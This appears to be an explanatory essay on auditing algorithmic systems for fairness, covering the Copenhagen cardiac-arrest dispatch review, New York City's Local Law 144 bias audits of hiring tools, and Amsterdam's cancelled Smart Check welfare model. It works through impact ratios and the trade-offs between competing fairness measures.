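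Zicari and colleagues found no justification for the balance the designers had chosen, and they called for "a firm decision on thresholds". They did not propose a threshold or say who should set it. They also discussed, but did not settle, whether dispatchers should have to follow every alert. Since the software catches more arrests, leaving dispatchers free to ignore it could be expected to lead to more deaths, but forcing them to obey it would conflict with the EU guidelines, which require human oversight.

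### Recommendations and no verdict

The panel set out to assess whether the system and its use were trustworthy. It published preliminary findings with five recommendations but did not give a yes-or-no answer on either question. It recommended broadening the training data, providing explanations for alerts, involving potential patients and callers in a redesign, studying how dispatchers' questions affect the software's accuracy, and asking the Danish authorities whether the software, which was not certified as a medical device, needed to be. The panel had not yet systematically verified the claims made for the system but planned to do so later.

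Zicari and colleagues intended the results to help decision makers choose between trade-offs, and they acknowledged that an owner can ignore the advice. They also concluded that there should be some requirement that independent experts can assess such a system before anyone deploys it, but dispatchers in Copenhagen were already using this one. A list of tensions can inform an owner who is willing to change the system, but it gives a regulator no basis for stopping an owner who refuses.

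The recommendation to explain alerts rests on weak evidence. The panel attributed the trial's result partly to dispatchers' lack of trust in software that gave no reasons, but the trial did not measure trust. Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022) examined the question further in *To explain or not to explain*, drawing on four workshops with 8 to 29 participants. Explanations could help a dispatcher judge whether an alert is sound, but Amann and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that explanations do not necessarily make people follow a system's predictions and can make wrong predictions harder to notice. They concluded that the value of explanations depends on the system, its users and its role in the decision. Several of them had also worked on the first review, which was less cautious about explanations.

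### Experts in place of patients and callers

The obvious objection to the review is that experts decided what mattered to patients and callers. The system's designers had consulted neither group, reasoning that the patients are clinically dead and that callers do not care how an alert looks to the dispatcher. This is a fair reason not to ask callers about screen design, but they may well care that software is analysing their words. In the trial, only dispatchers gave written consent, and the regional ethics committee had waived ethical approval. The panel asked whether the researchers should have consulted the community or sought consent afterwards, as is common in comparable American and British studies.

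People outside Copenhagen have raised the same concern. In *Seattle has been using AI to listen to every 911 medical call*, Constantin (2026) reports that Seattle's fire department had used software from the company Corti on all medical emergency calls since December 2023. The department had not told the public or put the software through the review that the city's surveillance ordinance provides for.

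Zicari and colleagues largely accept the objection. They included patient representatives and recommended involving future patients and callers, although the paper does not report separately what the representatives contributed. They also write that a definition of trustworthiness should match the expectations of the people affected. Interoperable Europe's *Z-Inspection® Initiative*, a European Commission web page based partly on an interview with Zicari, acknowledges that the results may depend on who is on the team and that some ethical questions may get too little attention. The initiative encourages broader participation to address these concerns.

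Experts were probably the right people to find some of the problems. The panel could ask the researchers whether the software missed arrests when callers had a strong dialect, while a caller affected by such an error would never learn of it. But expertise does not settle how many unnecessary ambulance trips people should accept, or whether they mind a machine listening. Survivors, bereaved relatives and past callers could have answered those questions afterwards, even though patients cannot answer during an arrest.

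### Changes to the method in 2025 and 2026

Z-Inspection has since become more closely tied to regulation and to earlier stages of design. *Getting Ready for the EU AI Act in Healthcare* (2025) presents it as preparation for the administrative steps that the EU's AI law requires. Interoperable Europe describes it as a complement to the law, because experts can repeat the assessment after a system is in use. The initiative also plans guidance on when the full method is worth the effort, and a faster process in which language software helps merge the experts' findings.

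*Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (Beuthan, Coffee and colleagues, 2026) applied the method in South Korea to a prototype that shows which genes contribute to a person's estimated risk of type 2 diabetes. The study combined the method with HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's procedure for assessing an AI system's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Three working groups covered ethics and law, healthcare, and technology. The technical group judged the tool not yet ready for clinical use, and the reviewers noted that nobody had tested whether it helped doctors explain genetic risk to patients.

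This is closer to a verdict than anything in the Copenhagen review. Another panel reached a similar conclusion about software that the Dutch province of Friesland was developing to map invasive grasses from satellite images. According to Interoperable Europe, the software was 80% accurate, compared with 65% for human-made maps, but the panel still considered it unready, partly because checks on the ground happened only every 12 years. Both panels could use an existing scale of technical readiness, so they did not have to decide which values should take priority.

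The Korean review does not resolve the objection about who speaks for patients. Beuthan and colleagues reserve "stakeholders" for those with "direct ownership" of the system's development and deployment, which leaves out the patients whose genes the system analyses. They do say patients' feedback will be important, and that designers need to understand diverse public opinions to resolve ethical tensions.

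Some AI components in the EU-funded MANOLO project are general tools not tied to a particular use, so the experts had no equivalent of the dispatcher or the caller around whom to build a scenario. AIODP's *Refining the TAI Approach* describes the project's solution as "triangulation", which combines an assessment that starts from the component with a top-down one.

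## New York City's bias audit law: a required measure with no pass mark

Unlike the Copenhagen panel, which chose its own questions and did not have to answer them with a number, New York City requires a specific measure for hiring software. Since July 2023, employers there who use such software have had to publish its impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group. But the law sets no ratio at which a tool fails, so an employer may keep using one with a very poor result.

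### Which tools need an audit

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* lets employers and employment agencies use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Such a tool produces a score, ranking, category or recommendation that substantially assists or replaces human judgement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which wrote the detailed rules, defined that last condition narrowly. An employer needs an audit only if it relies on the tool's output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or lets the output overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

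Whether the law applies depends on how a company organises its hiring as well as on the software, as Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Auditing Work*. Suppose two companies buy the same program to score applicants. The first weights the score at 50%, the interview at 30% and references at 20%, so it needs an audit. The second weights the score and the interview at 40% each, so it does not need one.

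The employer must commission the audit, although most employers lease their tools from vendors, who often hold the data. Groves and colleagues attribute this rule mainly to the city's limited jurisdiction over companies based elsewhere. The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. Several employers may share an audit that pools their data.

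Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit on its website. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. For each group, it lists the number of applicants, the selection or scoring rate, and the impact ratio. The auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Employers must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. A first violation costs up to $500 and later ones up to $1,500, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

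### Two versions of the impact ratio

For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates the usual impact ratio, which compares each group's selection rate with the highest. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor first finds the median, the score that divides all applicants into a higher and a lower half:

- scoring rate = people in the group who score above the median ÷ everyone in the group
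- impact ratio = the group's scoring rate ÷ the highest scoring rate of any group

The auditor makes these calculations for two sexes, seven racial or ethnic categories, and their 14 combinations, so a complete audit has 23 ratios.

The median is convenient because it works for any scoring scale, but employers rarely interview exactly half of their applicants. In this invented example, the employer interviews only the top 30 of 200:

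| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Scored above the median | 52 | 48 |
| Impact ratio by the scoring formula | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Scored high enough for an interview | 20 | 10 |
| Impact ratio for interviews | 1.00 | 0.50 |

If the auditor treats the program as a scoring tool, the employer publishes the 0.92, and the summary does not show that women are half as likely as men to get an interview. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), an analysis of the published audits, calls the median unrealistic for this reason and recommends that auditors measure differences across the whole range of scores.

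### What the law settles

The law specifies the measure and the groups to compare, but sets no threshold for failure. DCWP's rules illustrate the scoring formula with an employer that uses a tool to rate applicants for "culture fit". In the example, 75% of Hispanic men score above the median but only 25% of Asian women do, a ratio of 0.33. Under Local Law 144, the employer can publish that figure and keep using the tool. Other discrimination laws still apply, and candidates keep their right to sue.

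The city could have adopted the four-fifths rule as its threshold. Federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, which occurs when a hiring procedure disadvantages a group, whether or not the employer intended it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal workplace discrimination law, calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb". An employer may be able to justify a procedure with a ratio below 0.8, and can still lose a case over one with a higher ratio. DCWP based its calculations on the federal guidelines that contain the rule but left out the 0.8 benchmark.

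The benchmark's federal backing has since become less certain. According to *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026), a federal memo in June argued that enforcement based on disparate impact, another name for adverse impact, contradicts the main federal law against job discrimination. If federal agencies act on that view, employers with poor ratios will face less risk of federal enforcement, though not necessarily less risk of private lawsuits.

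The law also does not require evidence that a tool predicts job performance. The employer in DCWP's example does not have to define "culture fit" or show that it relates to job performance. A program that scored a large number of applicants at random would have impact ratios close to 1.

Age and disability are also missing from the required categories. Auditors may test for more than the law requires, but Gerchick and colleagues found that almost none published results for other groups. Applicants who stammer had their own row in the ethical matrix for the supermarket, but an audit covering only the required categories would not report results for them as a group.

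### The argument over the rules

DCWP published two drafts of the rules in 2022 and the final version in April 2023. Groves and colleagues analysed the 46 comments on the second draft. The commenters they could classify included 13 civil-society organisations, seven developers of hiring systems, six employment law firms, four auditing firms and three employment platforms. Few labour organisations took part, and only a few comments discussed in detail what the rules would mean for job seekers. Some of the researchers were themselves among the civil-society commenters.

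The main disputes were over which tools the law should cover and how independent auditors had to be. Vendors and platforms considered the law too broad, while civil-society groups expected companies to evade it. These groups often asked DCWP to drop the "substantially assist" condition, because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry wanted to keep it, and DCWP did. One platform wanted to let companies use internal teams instead of independent auditors, but auditing firms, which stood to gain from the independence requirement, supported it. Civil-society groups disagreed about whether to improve the law or scrap it. One coalition opposed it because it didn't cover software that assigns work or disciplines employees.

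Commenters on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* page saw the problem differently. NYU Langone Health, a hospital system that had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posted positions in a year, objected that the ten-day notice would prolong staff shortages. A commenter called Tim argued that the city should first consider how bad ordinary hiring is, since a recruiter may reject a CV after ten seconds without recording a reason. The auditing firm Holistic AI warned that small samples could cause problems and that the scoring formula could mislead when scores cluster around two separate values.

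DCWP accepted some technical criticisms. It replaced the average with the median in the scoring formula, allowed auditors to exclude very small groups, and required them to count people of unknown sex or race. According to Paul Hastings' *The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection Issues Final Rules*, it also broadened the definition of a covered tool by dropping a condition that developers must have refined the tool through cross-validation or with training and testing data. None of these changes settled how large a difference between groups is acceptable.

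### Few employers published an audit

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023 for audit reports and notices to candidates. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might, and found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Most of the sample came from companies that had hired Cornell University graduates, so it mainly represents professional jobs.

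These figures do not show how many employers broke the law. An employer without an audit may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or may be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Of 26 employers that answered their follow-up questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. But auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer removed a report that had shown ratios below 0.8 for two groups. Employers have a reason to withhold results, because a published ratio can become evidence in a lawsuit. Wright and colleagues put the city's maximum fine at $547,500 a year and note that federal or private cases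 can cost much more.

Gerchick and colleagues collected a larger set of 116 audits, from 44 reports, between July 2023 and early November 2024. In 53% of these audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. Much of the apparent conflict with the earlier result comes from counting audits instead of ratios. If nine in every 386 ratios are below 0.8, an audit with 23 independent ratios has a 42% chance of including at least one. This comparison is rough because ratios within an audit are not independent and the two samples differ.

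### Problems in the published figures

Missing data make the ratios less reliable than they look. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the missing people could change each ratio:

- lowest selection rate = selected ÷ (applicants + unknown)
- highest selection rate = (selected + unknown) ÷ (applicants + unknown)

Suppose a tool selects 45 of 100 women and 50% of men, so the women's ratio is 0.9. Another 50 applicants did not give their sex. If they were all women whom the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would be 45 ÷ 150 = 30% and their ratio would be 0.6. If they were all women whom it selected, the ratio would be 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios they could test this way might be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the people with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group.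 When they assumed instead that these people had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%.

Auditors may also use invented "test data" if an employer has too few real applicants for a statistically significant audit. About 16% of the reports used test data. In some cases the auditors generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. An audit based on random scores produces the required figures but doesn't show how the tool treats real people.

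Real data can mislead too, because auditors must choose which records to use. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Another described a client that had no data on applicants' gender and assumed an even split because the US population is roughly half male and half female. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that the rules let employers leave out certain periods if they disclose the omission, and that auditors have much of the discretion over which evidence to use and how to interpret it.

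### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) quotes its conclusion that enforcement was "ineffective". According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the Comptroller's staff tested the system by calling the city's 311 helpline with complaints about hiring tools, but most calls never reached DCWP. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer that was allegedly breaking the law.

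The Comptroller's staff also checked DCWP's review of 32 companies that had published audits. DCWP had found very little wrong, but the Comptroller's staff identified 17 potential violations of the auditing requirements, concerning matters such as the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence and the data. The two offices were applying the same law, so requiring a specific measure had not made them agree about whether employers had complied. None of the 17 was a finding that a tool had discriminated.

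DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. It agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including closer reviews of audits and monitoring of the annual deadline. But it declined to look for violations that no one had complained about, or to study why it received so few complaints. Relying on complaints leaves a serious gap, because people who do not know that software rejected them are unlikely to complain. Job applicants are often unaware that employers use AI tools to screen them, according to the Comptroller's announcement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted.

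Enforcement may become stricter. In November, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) told clients to expect "more aggressive and sophisticated" enforcement from DCWP under its commissioner, Sam Levine, and mentioned increased funding and staffing. That forecast is about the agency's work in general. Law firms that sell compliance advice also have an interest in predicting stricter enforcement. Even if DCWP enforced Local Law 144 perfectly, employers would have to publish their ratios but not improve them.

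### Comparable numbers and neglected disputes

Supporters of a fixed measure can point out that it prevents employers from choosing whichever measure makes their tool look best. It also gives outsiders figures to check. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish each group's pass rates, which ORCAA's report on HireVue did not include. A critic who thinks 0.8 is too lenient can apply a limit of 0.9 to the published figures.

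Impact ratios from different audits are less comparable than their shared formula suggests. By definition, an impact ratio cannot exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined contained at least one that did, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. Audits can also pool data from several employers. The audits of HireVue tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably repeated some of the same underlying results, so a candidate comparing these employers would partly be comparing identical numbers. Standard data and a central register of audits would fix much of this without changing the measure.

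Even with better data, people could read too much into a good ratio. One auditor declared that tools "passed" even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. A "culture fit" program with perfect ratios could still reward a personality type unrelated to the work, or reject people with disabilities. The audit does not address candidates' objections on either ground.

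This is a good reason not to treat the ratio as a verdict, but the law should still require it, because without a required measure employers could leave out racial differences too. A better law would keep the ratio and add evidence on job performance and on other groups, although legislators would then have to decide what counts as good performance and how to collect sensitive data on disability.

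Lawmakers could also add a pass mark. Wright and colleagues suggest a minimum ratio, "even if that floor is fundamentally arbitrary and blunt", because the current law makes it less risky for companies to withhold data than to reduce discrimination. The four-fifths rule already serves as an unofficial minimum. Most of the 17 people Groves and colleagues interviewed called it a flawed target that they had to address to satisfy clients.

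An official floor would need further rules for small groups. In DCWP's example of a selection tool, seven of 17 Native American women are selected, which gives a ratio of 0.79. One more would have raised it to 0.90. Each audit has 23 ratios, so legislators would have to decide whether one below the floor is enough to ban a tool. A ban could also push employers back to human recruiters, and the law does not require employers to publish impact ratios for them. A candidate who sees a ratio of 0.7 for the software therefore cannot tell whether a human would have been fairer. Wright and colleagues want employers to report on the human alternative too, which employers could do with the same formula.

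## Amsterdam's welfare model: four fairness measures and a disputed purpose

New York City requires hiring software to be measured for bias but sets no pass mark, and its law does not cover the human recruiters whom the software replaces. Amsterdam's welfare department went further with Smart Check, a model it developed from 2019 to decide which welfare applications to investigate. The department chose its own measure of bias, tested its caseworkers as well as the model, and stopped the project in November 2023 because it could not rule out discrimination. In March 2022, a council that included welfare recipients had already asked the city to stop, mainly for reasons that no bias test could address.

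### Fewer and better investigations

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application and may pass it to investigators, who can request bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home, sometimes unannounced. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city and former fraud investigator, said that in those cases the city may have "wrongly harassed people".

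Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* draws the project's aims from the city's internal documents. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants while rejecting a larger share of those it investigated, avoid bias against vulnerable groups, and outperform its caseworkers. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection. It also had reason to be careful, because in a national scandal over childcare benefits, the authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

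Smart Check gave each application a risk score based on 15 inputs. *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public register of government algorithms, lists inputs about the applicant's address, housing situation, income, assets and earlier benefits. The developers left out gender and nationality, and tried to avoid inputs that could stand in for them, such as postcodes. They used an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that makes it easier to see how the inputs produce a score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went on to further checks.

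The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, so it learned from what city staff had considered worth investigating. The city admitted that this label was open to interpretation. In *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, Weerts (2026) warns that a model trained on human judgements can reproduce human prejudices. She adds that a poor definition of fraud may disadvantage people who make more mistakes because Dutch is not their first language. Smart Check looked for incorrect applications, whatever the cause. Flagging someone who had misread a form could therefore count as a correct detection, as could flagging someone who had hidden their savings.

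### Three approvals and one refusal

The city consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte, and all three approved the project. It also consulted the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. City staff presented the model to the Council in autumn 2021 and returned for two more meetings. In March 2022 the Council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued".

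The city's summary on openresearch.amsterdam gives three reasons. The Council considered it discriminatory to treat age as a risk factor for fraud. It thought that catching a small percentage of irregular applications did not justify processing so much personal data. It also objected that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

In response, the developers removed age and other variables, took more care to show that they were using personal data responsibly, and continued working on the model. The city's summary credits citizens with a "crucial role" in the model's development. That is fair regarding the choice of variables, but the Council had asked the city to abandon the model.

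Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole Council would ever have supported Smart Check, and said there was "too much emotion" in the group. But the Council also argued in its letter that screening everyone was excessive because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city could reply that it was also looking for errors, which can leave people in debt. The two sides were therefore counting different things when they judged whether the model was worthwhile.

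Elected politicians had even less influence. City council members learned of the project in March 2023, the month officials planned to begin the pilot. One member, Elisabeth IJmker, felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking it to decide.

### The first model by four measures

The city's analysts ran the first model in May 2022 on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and found that it was biased against migrants and men. Specialists had reinvestigated the flagged cases, without consequences for the applicants, to see which flags were correct.

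Lighthouse Reports published the first model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 34.58% | 53.04% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% | Non-Dutch |

The model flagged 346 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants, 137 of them wrongly, and 530 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, 177 of them wrongly. Non-Dutch applicants were more likely to face a needless investigation, but a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. An auditor who used only the false discovery rate, the share of flags that are wrong, would have concluded that the model was biased against Dutch people.

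The size of the gap also depends on the measure. Lighthouse Reports writes that people without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be "wrongly selected". This matches the false positive share, since 17.68 ÷ 13.70 is 1.29. The false positive rate shows a larger gap, with honest non-Dutch applicants 70% more likely to be flagged than honest Dutch ones. "Wrongly selected" could refer to either measure, so readers need to know which total the auditor divided by.

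### What can and cannot be equal

The measures in the table conflict partly because the groups have different base rates. The 2016 dispute over COMPAS involved the same problem. ProPublica objected to unequal false positive rates for Black and white defendants, and the software's maker replied that a given score meant about the same risk of reoffending for both groups. Researchers then showed that imperfect software generally cannot satisfy both demands when the groups reoffend at different rates.

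The proof is short. Let *p* be a group's base rate, and let the detection rate be the share of cases worth investigating that the model flags. As shares of the whole group:

- correct flags = *p* × detection rate
- wrong flags = (1 − *p*) × false positive rate

The false discovery rate (FDR) is wrong flags divided by all flags, so the ratio of wrong flags to correct ones is FDR ÷ (1 − FDR). Dividing the second line by the first gives:

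- FDR ÷ (1 − FDR) = [(1 − *p*) × false positive rate] ÷ [*p* × detection rate]

Rearranged, this is:

- false positive rate = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [FDR ÷ (1 − FDR)] × detection rate

The Amsterdam figures fit the equation. Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives 1 − *p*, so the base rates were about 47.0% for Dutch applicants and 59.7% for non-Dutch applicants. The detection rates were about 44.4% and 59.2%. The equation then gives false positive rates of 0.259 for Dutch applicants (0.888 × 0.656 × 0.444) and 0.439 for non-Dutch applicants (1.482 × 0.500 × 0.592), which match the published rates.

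If the false discovery rate and the detection rate are the same in both groups, everything on the right of the equation is equal except *p*. The false positive rates must then differ. More exactly, when base rates differ and a model makes both correct and wrong flags in each group:

- the false discovery rate, the false positive rate and the detection rate cannot all be equal;
- the false positive rate and the false positive share cannot both be equal, because the share is the rate multiplied by 1 − *p*;
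- the selection rate, the false positive rate and the detection rate cannot all be equal unless the model flags honest people as often as everyone else, which makes it useless for finding errors.

But the selection rate, the false discovery rate and the false positive share can each be equal across the two groups at the same time. The next table compares the first model with two invented ones, using rounded base rates of 47% and 60%. Each cell gives the Dutch figure, then the non-Dutch one.

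| | First model | Invented model X | Invented model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 35%, 53% | 40%, 40% | 39%, 44% |
| False discovery rate | 40%, 33% | 25%, 25% | 27%, 18% |
| False positive share | 14%, 18% | 10%, 10% | 11%, 8% |
| False positive rate | 26%, 44% | 19%, 25% | 20%, 20% |
| Detection rate | 44%, 59% | 64%, 50% | 60%, 60% |

Model X treats the groups equally by the first three measures. As a result, it catches a smaller share of the errors in non-Dutch applications and flags a larger share of honest non-Dutch applicants. Model Y equalises these two shares across the groups, so the first three measures differ.

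Lighthouse Reports overstates the conflict when it writes that, if base rates differ, reducing bias in the false positive rate will "invariably" increase bias in the false discovery rate, the selection rate or both. Model X is a counterexample, because all five of its gaps are smaller than the first model's. Model X is more accurate than the model the city had, however, and the city might not have been able to build it. The warning is more reasonable for developers who adjust a model without making it more accurate, but improving one measure does not necessarily worsen another.

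### Why the city chose the false positive share

The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it was concerned about the harm of needless investigations and wanted to spread them evenly across groups. It rejected the false discovery rate because it thought this measure focused too much on how efficiently the model made predictions and too little on the model's overall effect on vulnerable groups.

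The choice has some merit. Weerts notes that frequent checks on one group can create a distorted and stigmatising picture of that group, and that this collective disadvantage can count as discrimination. A measure that divides by the whole group reflects part of this burden. The measure is also practical, because the city only has to investigate the people the model flags. To calculate the false positive rate, the city would also have to find out how many of the unflagged applicants were honest.

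But an honest applicant may care more about the false positive rate. Under model X, which passes the city's test perfectly, an honest non-Dutch applicant has a 25% chance of being flagged, against 19% for an honest Dutch one, because both groups receive the same number of wrong flags but the non-Dutch group has fewer honest members. Model Y gives honest people in both groups the same chance of being flagged, but it would count as biased against Dutch applicants under the city's test.

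Equality by any of these measures can also leave everyone worse off. The first model could have passed the city's test if it had wrongly flagged another 40 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants. Until 2007 the city visited the home of every applicant, so every group had a selection rate, false positive rate and detection rate of 100%. The city's separate aim of investigating fewer people was therefore an important part of its standard.

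### Reweighting the training data

The team expected the city to cancel the project if it could not correct the bias, so it reweighted the training data. Among applications considered worth investigating, the team gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to those from people with a non-Western nationality. It did the opposite for the remaining applications.

Suppose the training data contain 100 Western applicants, 40 of them worth investigating, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them worth investigating. The developers give each of the 40 Western applicants worth investigating a weight of 1.25 and each of the other 60 a weight of 0.83. They give each of the 60 non-Western applicants worth investigating a weight of 0.83 and each of the other 40 a weight of 1.25. In the weighted data, half of each group is worth investigating, so nationality no longer helps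 to predict the label.

This removes the difference between the groups, whatever caused it. Caseworkers may have been too suspicious of non-Western applicants, or those applicants may have made more errors because the forms were in a second language. Weerts points out that nobody can tell from the data alone whether such an association comes from poor labels or from inequality in society.

After reweighting, the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants were almost the same. De Koning joined the team around this time and took the result as permission to go on: "Because it was fair … we could continue the process." In internal tests, the model appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved scrutiny.

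Other gaps remained or grew. The team had not tried to correct the bias against men, which persisted. Lighthouse Reports found that the difference in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants increased substantially. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants before the reweighting, and that gap widened too. After publication, the city told the reporters that its bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children.

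Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that a model could appear fair to migrants and to women but still discriminate against migrant women. This is hard to test because the groups quickly become small. Five yes-or-no characteristics produce 32 combinations, so if the roughly 1,600 applications in the later pilot had been spread evenly, each combination would have had about 50. Bias against a group that small could easily be mistaken for chance.

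### The pilot

The sources give different dates for the pilot. Lighthouse Reports dates it from June to August 2023, and the Algorithm Register from April to July. The city's summary and *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* (Çapkurt, 2025), a legal article that draws on the city's final evaluation, both give April to August, which is the best-supported range. The register entry describes the pilot as still under way, so its July end date was probably only a plan.

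Çapkurt, who is also vice-chair of the Personal Data Commission that had approved the project, gives the most exact figures. The model scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408 of them, or 26%. Staff went through a six-question checklist for each flagged application before deciding whether to pass it to a specialist. The application form included a notice about the model and an opt-out, which nobody used.

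The first model had wrongly flagged more men and non-Dutch applicants, but in the pilot women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports could not fully explain this reversal.

Chance may account for some of the gap. Suppose half the 408 flags were wrong and equal numbers of men and women applied. A 22% difference would then mean that about 112 women and 92 men were wrongly flagged. A gap at least this large would occur about 13% of the time even if the model treated the sexes alike. In its own summary, the city calls the bias analysis inconclusive, which probably describes the result for women better than a finding of discrimination against them would.

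Accounts of the model's effectiveness conflict more seriously. According to Lighthouse Reports, the pilot mostly led to more investigations, while the chance that a flagged application deserved one barely changed. But the city says in its summary that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and that false positives decreased. Çapkurt, citing a letter from the alderman responsible, also reports that the model selected applications more effectively than caseworkers did.

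Both accounts could be true if the city meant the proportion of flags that were wrong, which the pilot aimed to reduce. Suppose caseworkers flag 100 applications and are wrong about 55 of them, while the model flags 200 and is wrong about 104. The model would be slightly more accurate by that measure, with 52% of its flags wrong instead of 55%. But almost twice as many people would face a needless investigation, so the model would still fail to meet the aim of bothering fewer people.

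The extra flags probably arose partly because the training data were unrepresentative. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the beneficiary population. If 7% of applicants deserve an investigation, a model with the first model's error rates for Dutch people would flag 27% of applicants, and 89% of those flags would be wrong. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have corrected the number of flags by raising the threshold, but not the new bias.

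De Koning and others wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. In late November 2023 the alderman for social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, announced he was stopping the pilot, and the city council agreed the following April. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says the pilot ended in autumn 2024, but this conflicts with the organisation's own methodology and with the city's summary. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

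### A condition that no model could meet

According to the city's summary, Groot Wassink stopped the project because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. Çapkurt objects that nobody can exclude bias with certainty, and that the important questions are how much bias is acceptable and how to minimise it. This is a good objection, because the city had chosen a goal and a failure criterion but set a condition for continuing without specifying how large a gap it would tolerate or how sure it had to be.

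A threshold could have changed the verdict. The city could have borrowed the four-fifths rule from American hiring, which would require the lower false positive share to be at least 80% of the higher one. The first model would have narrowly failed for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, with a ratio of 13.70 ÷ 17.68 = 0.77. A 22% difference between women and men would narrowly pass, at 1 ÷ 1.22 = 0.82. The four-fifths rule has no special authority in Dutch welfare, but with any stated limit, the team would have known what it had to achieve.

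The model failed by the city's standard, although the standard was partly unreasonable and the evidence on effectiveness is mixed. If the pilot had investigated fewer people and shown no worrying differences between groups, the city would presumably have continued.

### An objection to the purpose

Two months before the analysts ran the first model and found bias against migrants, the Participation Council asked the city to stop, so its verdict did not depend on the pilot. The city removed age from the inputs, and could have met the demand for transparency by publishing more. But equal false positive shares would not have addressed the Council's claim that the experiment itself affected citizens' fundamental rights.

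The complaint about proportionality is a partial exception because it relied on a figure, the fraud rate. If 30% of applications had been fraudulent instead of 3%, some members might have accepted more intrusive checks. But the pilot was not designed to test how much intrusion catching an error would justify, and better results on bias would not have settled that question.

De Zwart rejected the purpose more explicitly. He said that the city had used every tool recommended for responsible AI but had continued with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". He questioned whether a government may use data on past behaviour to judge future behaviour that it cannot predict. This objection only partly fits Smart Check, because the model estimated whether a submitted application contained errors, which investigators could check. His objection is stronger if it concerns suspicion, because the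 model singled out applicants who resembled other people the city had investigated, before anyone had evidence against them.

*Automating Suspicion* (2026) argues that measures of algorithmic fairness give only an illusion of clarity, and it includes a chapter called "Risk profiling is inherently discriminatory". For someone who holds this view, a lower false positive share would make profiling less harmful, but not acceptable.

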